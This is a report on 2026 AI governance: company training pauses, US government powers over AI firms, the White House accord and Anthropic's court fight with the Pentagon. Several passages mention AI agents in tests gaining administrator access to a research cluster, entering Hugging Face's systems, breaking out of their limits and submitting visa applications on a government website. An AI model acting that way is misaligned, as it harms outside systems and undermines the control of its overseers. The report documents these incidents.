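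Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company halted outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its internal tests, until it had better safeguards. It also paused the riskier environments used in reinforcement learning for several weeks, and most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models, but the pause covered only some of the environments used to train them.

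Anthropic had taken bigger steps in the spring, before any public incident. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them and repaired those before using them again. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. This is Anthropic's own account, and the effort missed the tests in which the incidents were happening. But the company appears to have accepted product delays before anyone outside had complained.

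Altman and Dario Amodei made opposite decisions about a stock listing. Anthropic listed on 19 November, sixteen weeks after disclosing the breaches, and its shares opened 34% above the offer price. Hindustan Times reported that Amodei argued the listing would strengthen the company's resolve by improving its finances. The day before the listing, Altman told a New York audience that he did not know whether Anthropic's approach was safe, and that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either.

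Meta's role in the year's events is less well documented. Mark Zuckerberg disclosed in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so it matters little whether the board was involved.

### Who took each decision

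The table lists who announced each decision or appears to have made it. Companies seldom describe internal approvals in public, so directors may have been involved even where the entry is "none shown".

| Decision | Who took it | What it cost | What it protected | Board's part on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February | Company leaders | Some credibility with safety advocates | Its freedom to keep pace with competitors | Approval required by the 2024 policy |
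| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments, April | Company leaders, research and security teams | About a month of changes; most new product features | The quality of its training | None shown |
| OpenAI restarts cyber tests after an outage, July | Managers and security staff | Nothing at the time | The testing schedule | None shown; the directors may not have known |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, July–August | Executives | Delays to research; engineers' time | Outside systems and its own network | None shown |
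| OpenAI holds its largest run until 28 August | Executives | More than five weeks on that run | The same | None shown |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training and cyber tests, July–August | Executives | Several weeks on part of its training | Outside systems | None shown |
| OpenAI slows Astra, then releases it, August–September | Executives, probably on internal safety advice | Less than four weeks | Potential targets of cyberattacks | None shown, though the committee can halt a release |
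| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | Executives | A serious competitive cost, by its own account | Government sites and other outside systems | None shown |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Executives | A planned October release | Users and outside systems | None shown |
| OpenAI rules out a 2026 listing, September | Altman, publicly | Possibly an earlier listing | Time for safety work; its reputation | None shown, though directors must authorise a listing |
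| Anthropic lists its shares, November | Directors and executives | Closer scrutiny from the market | Its finances | Required by law |

Directors certainly or very probably took part in two decisions, Anthropic's change of policy and its listing. Neither was a decision to stop work. This may only reflect what companies choose to publish, but outsiders have no example from these months of directors holding back an executive.

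### Did safety override commerce?

OpenAI and Anthropic both present the pauses as evidence that they put safety ahead of speed. OpenAI delayed its most powerful model, lost weeks on its largest training run and gave up a planned product release. Anthropic took engineers off its products in the spring. It has also reported delaying the first, large-scale stage of training for new models by six weeks, but does not attribute that delay to any incident.

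The pauses can also look short and cheap. The companies kept selling their existing models throughout. OpenAI stated that the July events did not affect its products or customer data, so the pause cost it future revenue at most. Anthropic's 150 engineers were less than 3% of the 5,300 people it employed in September. Neither company has published what a pause cost in dollars, so outsiders cannot check phrases like "great cost".

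Stopping in July was also not much of a sacrifice. Before OpenAI noticed them, the agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Almost any company with intruders in its network would shut down the affected systems, whatever it thought about AI safety, and its lawyers and customers would expect it to. The August pause is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would weigh safety against money if it had a real choice.

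The decisions leaders made before any harm occurred are better evidence of whether they put caution ahead of the schedule. OpenAI slowed Astra because of test results, and reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for the same reason. Anthropic froze its training environments because its reviewers could not keep up. These decisions put caution first, though the companies also had some commercial reason to make them, since few businesses want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions.

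Safety concerns seem to have changed the companies' timetables by weeks and, in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, perhaps by months. There is no sign that they changed what either company was trying to build. Anthropic had already given up its promise to stop for as long as necessary regardless of what its competitors did, and Amodei's assurances on the day of the listing did not restore that promise.

Deciding when to restart was probably harder than deciding to stop. OpenAI restarted its tests in July after repairing the system that had failed. Three days after the agents resumed communicating, they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under stricter requirements, but had to stop again in September. In both cases, as far as is publicly known, the people who wanted the work to continue also judged whether it was safe. After the July attack, OpenAI promised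 clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. It now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, but it has not named the people who can approve a restart.

Outside researchers may soon be able to check some of these judgements. On 16 November, the day California sued the company, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models from inside. Apollo will send six people for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. OpenAI said the agreements fulfil a voluntary accord with the White House. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed them but argued that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's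 offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. The evaluators will assess and report, but OpenAI will still decide when to restart a run.

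## What can security agencies require of an AI company?

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in July and August 2026 were voluntary. In June, however, the US government had sent Anthropic a letter forcing it to withdraw its two newest models. No American law gives officials general power over what an AI company trains or releases, and the letter relied on an export law.

Officials can compel a company only where a particular law allows it. They have many more ways to influence a company, because they buy its products, test its models, decide which of its staff may see classified information and supply some of its directors. A company may lawfully refuse an official's request, but it can lose a lot of money by refusing.

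### Five legal powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate a company's materials, services and facilities, and make it fill defence orders first. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The act also lets the government demand information, and President Biden used that power in October 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

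Congress wrote the Defense Production Act for wartime industry, and no court has settled how far it applies to software. The government could probably require a company to fill its order for an existing model, or for time on the company's computers, before a commercial customer's. Its power to make a company retrain a model or remove its safeguards is much less clear. Commerce Department rules let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale. A company would argue that it does not supply a model without safeguards, and the government would reply that this is the same product with different settings. If the government won, the act would give it considerable power over a company's internal decisions.

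A supply-chain risk designation can shut a company out of some government contracts, but the company can still build its models and sell them to other customers. Under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from contracts for national-security systems if an adversary might use its product to sabotage or spy on them. Officials must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and they must notify Congress. A 2018 law gives other agencies a similar power, normally after the supplier has had a chance to respond. Section 3252's references to sabotage fit a foreign supplier better than an American one that disagrees with the Pentagon about contract terms, which became an issue when the Pentagon designated Anthropic.

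Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending technology abroad or sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export". It can impose this requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a general rule. Congress exempted these decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a company that sued would have to rely mostly on constitutional arguments. Export controls generally do not cover software that a company has already published for anyone to download. They formally cover only exports, but a company with foreign customers and engineers may be unable to separate its exports from the rest of its business.

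The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign takeovers. Since 2018 it has also reviewed smaller foreign investments that bring a board seat or access to sensitive technical information. The president can block a deal, and courts cannot review his finding that the deal threatens national security. The committee reviews changes in ownership, but the conditions it sets can also limit how a company is run. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets the president veto some decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. An AI company could face similar terms if it sought a large foreign investment, but the committee has no power over a purely American deal.

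The government's secrecy rules are based mainly on executive orders and apply to companies that choose to do classified work. The company's senior manager and security officers must have clearances, and each director must either have a clearance or be formally excluded from classified material. The agencies therefore influence which directors can supervise this work. Similarly, Anthropic's trustees can ask the company for information, but it is not allowed to give classified information to a trustee without a clearance. Trustees might then have to judge management's conduct on a contract without knowing its purpose.

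| Power | What it reaches directly | Could it stop a model's release? | Could it force one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Production and delivery for defence | Only indirectly, by taking up the company's computers | Perhaps to the government; untested |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Government customers and their contractors | No | No |
| Export controls | Foreign customers and foreign staff | Yes, in practice | No |
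| Foreign investment review | Owners, and governance through conditions on a deal | Only if a condition allowed it | Only if a condition allowed it |
| Secrecy rules | Classified information and the people who may see it | Only where the work is classified | No |

### How the government withdrew Claude Fable 5

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the order asked companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). According to a clause quoted in the newsletter Subtle Reality Shift (2026), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

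Despite the clause, officials used a power they already had under another law. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic would need a licence to export, re-export or transfer Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and would face financial and civil penalties if it did so without one. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Another company had claimed that it could get round the models' safeguards. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

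Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) presents the evidence as thin. The company says officials gave no written details, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It claims that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses, and argues that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's description is fair.

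Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law, but that this letter did not meet that standard.

The directive covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and said this was necessary to comply. That is plausible, because it could hardly check the nationality of every user overnight. But cutting off American customers also made the directive harder for the government to maintain.

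The complaint seems to have come from Amazon. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the contact when Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's safety. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes, but by taking its concerns to the government it apparently helped bring about a result it could not have produced as an investor. Amazon also competes with Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that it had a commercial motive, and a company that finds a serious flaw ought to report it.

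In late June officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, ending the standoff after 18 days. The letter cited the export bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But the German broadcaster DW, relaying Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. The Commerce Department had used its power over exports to obtain promises about how Anthropic runs its security.

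The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the episode as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The government also improvised. Lutnick signed the letter, Bessent handled the complaint although he does not oversee AI testing, and Axios reported that Bessent was clashing with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, over who should lead the response. A company in Anthropic's position could not easily have known whose agreement it needed before the launch.

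### GPT-5.6 and voluntary tests

Officials also reportedly approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release that summer, though they had less legal authority than "approved" suggests. The June order left testing voluntary, and OpenAI is not publicly known to have received a letter like Anthropic's. Without such a letter, it could lawfully have released the model against officials' wishes. After 12 June, though, every developer had an obvious reason to wait for officials to agree. There is too little evidence to tell whether OpenAI changed the model or its release date because of officials.

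By August the White House had written a framework for testing the cyber abilities of frontier models and had privately briefed selected companies on it. Under the framework, Semafor reported, the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. A Semafor writer was more forgiving, suggesting that the government was keeping little secret because it had not yet worked out much of a method.

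Thierer's objection seems stronger. If the testing is really voluntary, secrecy mainly harms smaller developers who do not know what officials will ask for. But if officials can respond to a refusal with an export-control letter, companies and the public both need to know the standard. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Nolan (2026) that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

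Testing before release does not protect a company from government orders afterwards. Anthropic claims that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours examining Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The British institute can advise and publish but cannot block a release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which can block one.

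The tests also cover only part of what a safety committee would want to know. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety in general. A model could pass a test of how easily strangers can misuse it and still break out of its limits on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July during the company's tests.

### Contracts, clearances and former officials

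Defence contracts matter less for their size than for the access they bring to classified networks and other government customers, and for making officials familiar with a company's products. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a maximum that is little more than 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Google accepted new Pentagon work in 2026 despite strong opposition from its staff, whose protests in 2018 had led it not to renew its Project Maven contract.

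The government decides who gets a security clearance and can revoke it. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that these decisions belong largely to the executive branch, so a company has little chance of overturning one. Officials can also treat a company's ordinary hiring as a security issue. In a court filing quoted by Axios' *AI+ Government*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote that Anthropic's use of foreign workers increased its risk because China's intelligence law might require some of them to cooperate with the Chinese state. He acknowledged that other AI companies also employ foreigners, but thought their leaders' assurances and conduct reduced the danger.

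Several former officials now help govern AI companies. Paul Nakasone, who ran the National Security Agency until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Edward Snowden, who leaked the agency's documents in 2013, called the appointment a betrayal of the public's rights. Two of the four trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have national-security experience. Richard Fontaine worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, and Christopher Stubbs advises the government on defence and technology.

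These former officials owe their duties to the company or the trust, and none is publicly known to have passed on an agency's wishes. They may still share the agencies' assumptions about which threats matter most, but the trust's membership did not stop Anthropic from refusing the Pentagon's terms in 2026. Former officials can also help a board supervise classified work, since they are more likely to qualify for a clearance and to recognise an unusual request.

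Paul Christiano has closer current ties to the government. He was head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He also sits on the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. His experience is valuable to both, but he now advises the agency that tests frontier models while helping to govern a company that makes them.

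### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell other companies' models through their clouds, did not sign. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check them, and a committee of directors to evaluate the results. *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times) reported that the companies also promised to prevent their tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

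Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps could later become law.

For directors, the most important part of the accord is the review by a board committee. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that they could supervise Altman only using what he told them. An auditor who reports to a committee gives directors a source of information that the chief executive does not control. But the company hires the auditor, and the accord is not known to give the committee any power to stop work.

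Its effect will also depend on who chooses the directors. Zuckerberg and Musk signed the accord for Meta and SpaceX, and they also choose the people who will review how well they kept it. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee that could do the review. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so it is unclear whether it counts as a committee of the company's own board.

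The accord had no public deadlines until 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. The companies then agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). OpenAI had already presented its November agreements with outside evaluators as meeting the accord. Studying whether models deceive their developers differs somewhat from auditing whether a company followed its own rules, and the White House has not explained which it expects.

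### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he now prefers for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Michael, from the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

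The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The Argentine newspaper El Cronista noted in October that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. But its leaders have legal powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can demand documents, and demanded them from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Michael's department buys AI and can designate suppliers as risks. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reported that the Force would also recommend how the government could respond to incidents under powers it already holds. Lutnick's June letter had shown how broadly an existing power can be used.

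At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and started a 120-day clock for its recommendations, which would make them due by 12 February 2027. *The Task Force Is Real* (The White Rabbit Report, 2026), a newsletter article, summarises a copy of the charter that Politico obtained. The charter's subjects include risks, civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for models and overregulation, and it lets the Force extend the deadline. The members also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the accord, and Michael was to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks.

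The leaders had warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs, but no federal law required such notification. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reported that the administration's testing framework had no process for public incident reports. Congress had not defined what an incident was or who should investigate it. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

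The Force's first case involved Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Anthropic had searched its records in August and reported no further incidents as serious as its four breaches. It is unclear whether the company missed the visa applications or found them and thought them minor. A reporting rule would have to specify which of those it must disclose. Clayton told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and prevent a repeat. He said the Force was considering mandatory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

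Mandatory reports would probably need a new law or a broad reading of an old one, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may instead let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers and has statutory power to approve or reject its rules. A self-regulatory body for AI would have no such supervisor unless Congress created one.

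In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's group and coordinate prosecutions and civil cases involving AI. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it also takes over the work of a task force the department created in January to challenge state AI laws. That could matter to OpenAI, since California's attorney general has done the most to enforce limits on the company. His suit relies on general business law, though, which would be harder for the department to challenge than an AI statute.

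By early December the Force had set dates for the accord and issued warnings, but it had not publicly ordered any company to stop training or withhold a model. At the meeting on 3 December, its members repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. thezvi reported in *AI #197* that, in the same week, US agencies and several technology companies were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Both positions can be right if current encryption is safe for now but slow to replace.

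### How China controls its AI companies

China's government has wider formal powers than the US government and less need to rely on laws written for other fields. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their models with the internet regulator. This amounts to the approval requirement that Trump disclaimed in his June order. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. State investors have also bought 1% stakes in units of some internet companies, including ByteDance, and used them to appoint a director.

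The authorities can also influence a company through its employees. In March 2025 The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding some of their passports. Officials were reportedly screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. It isn't clear how much of this the state ordered and how much the company did to stay on good terms with it. Researchers who cannot leave the country lose much of the bargaining power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023.

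The founders of Manus, which makes AI agents, started the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore to try to put it beyond the Chinese government's control. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal followed rules on technology exports and overseas investment. According to press reports that spring, the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review, then ordered the companies to undo the purchase.

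The American committee on foreign investment can also reverse a completed deal, as it did in 2020 when it made a Chinese owner sell the dating app Grindr. The larger difference is in how officials treat the people involved. Lutnick's letter kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from two models for 18 days. This was a serious restriction based on nationality, but it did not stop anyone from resigning or travelling. Anthropic also published its objections the same night, whereas DeepSeek is not known to have publicly objected to any restriction on its staff.

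## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic change its contract terms four months before the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models. When Anthropic refused, the administration banned its products across the federal government and designated it a supply-chain risk. One federal court has struck down most of those measures, and another has upheld a designation under a different law.

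### The two uses Anthropic excluded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude with looser rules than the commercial one. It could use Claude Gov to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The rules prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision, and mass surveillance of Americans, but not of foreigners. Anthropic could enforce these limits only as terms of a contract, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor shut the model down.

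For most of two years the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, while discussing Claude's use on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two limits.

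Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave, a concern that would weaken as models improved. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so his objection to surveillance would grow stronger with better models. For example, the government can lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements, and a capable model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

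### The deadline of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. By Heck's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

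Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that its technology is essential to national security.

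On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

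Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic was potentially the most damaging measure. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon and also supply much of Anthropic's computing. Taken literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized it.

Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment on Monday 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the result. Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on contract terms, but they did not reach a deal.

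### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth made one designation under section 3252 and another under section 4713 of Title 41, part of the 2018 law on federal purchasing. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore sued both there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

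In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech substantially motivated that response. The government could defeat the claim by proving that it would have done the same without that speech.

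Lin found evidence of the government's motive in its own documents. In his announcement, Hegseth complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press. Nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern about the company before the dispute became public.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process under the Fifth Amendment. A company facing such a penalty is normally entitled to notice and a chance to respond, but Anthropic saw the reasons for its designation only after it sued. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's staff testified that the company could do neither once a model was deployed. The government offered no contrary evidence and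 stopped relying on the claim.

Lin then held that the designation did not fit section 3252. In her view, the law covers covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

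The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in the Pentagon's choice of AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

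On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the designation. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing certain tasks. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

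The wording of the two laws partly explains the different results. Section 3252 requires the risk to come from an adversary. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design, so the Pentagon does not have to show that the person is hostile.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
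| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Main question | Did the Pentagon have grounds to expect covert sabotage? | Could it reasonably fear that design choices would block authorised work? |
| Does Anthropic's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Retaliation claim | Accepted | Rejected |
| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and ban on contractors' dealings struck down | Designation upheld for defence work |

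The majority wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. That is true of the two definitions, but the rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation. Lin found that Hegseth and Trump had punished Anthropic for its speech. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its views. Both courts were judging decisions Hegseth made in the same week over the same dispute.

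Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, also appointed by a Republican president, dissented because she read the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk differently. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did" fall within the definition, but this must be an error for "did not", since she voted against upholding the designation. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, while Katsas and Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

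### What the Pentagon can still bar

The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it on defence work. The remaining designation does not bar civilian agencies from buying Claude, and contractors can use it for their other business. Lin's order did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

Her ruling caused some confusion among contractors. Mondaq published a law firm's advice that the designation was "no longer in effect" and that companies could consider returning to Claude. That was true of the section 3252 designation, but the section 4713 designation had been in force since March, so a contractor who followed the advice on a defence project could have broken the rules.

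The government was also inconsistent. In April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was telling its other offices to remove the company's products. Michael, who wrote the risk assessment, became one of the leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force in October. Anthropic had joined the White House accord on AI safety four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit.

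On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November, a few days before the company listed its shares.

### Who decided at Anthropic

Amodei made Anthropic's case in the emails, at the meeting with Hegseth and in the public refusal. Lin's account of the negotiations also mentions Heck, but not the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Chief executives normally consult their directors before putting billions of dollars of revenue at risk, and Amodei may well have done so, but there is no public record of a vote. The trust could not have decided the matter alone, because it did not have a majority on the board until April.

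The contract was small enough for executives to handle, but the administration's response was not, since Anthropic thought it could cost the company at least ten times the contract's maximum value. Amodei also published a long essay on AI risks and gave an interview to The New York Times while he was negotiating. Lin rightly treated this as protected speech. But if Michael's memo described his reasoning accurately, arguing in public made the dispute more dangerous for the company, and directors might reasonably have wanted a say in whether to do it.

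In a memo to staff on 27 February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump, and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". The Information published the leaked memo on 4 March, the day Michael wrote that a deal was close. Amodei apologised for its tone. The leak cannot have caused the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before, but it is unlikely to have helped the talks.

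Anthropic told the court that removing the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. As a public benefit corporation, it can weigh that purpose against lost sales, so a shareholder would have had trouble suing over the refusal.

### Investors, cloud partners and the cost

Anthropic told Lin that if the measures took full effect, it expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers asked about the designation, and some investors were worried. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

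Reuters reported in September that, according to Anthropic, the designation "has cost it billions of dollars". This claim is stronger than the forecast, and it is hard to assess because Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, far more than in any earlier year. Lin gave the growth little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures by then. But the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout, so the growth suggests that Anthropic can afford to lose the Pentagon's business if it loses no other.

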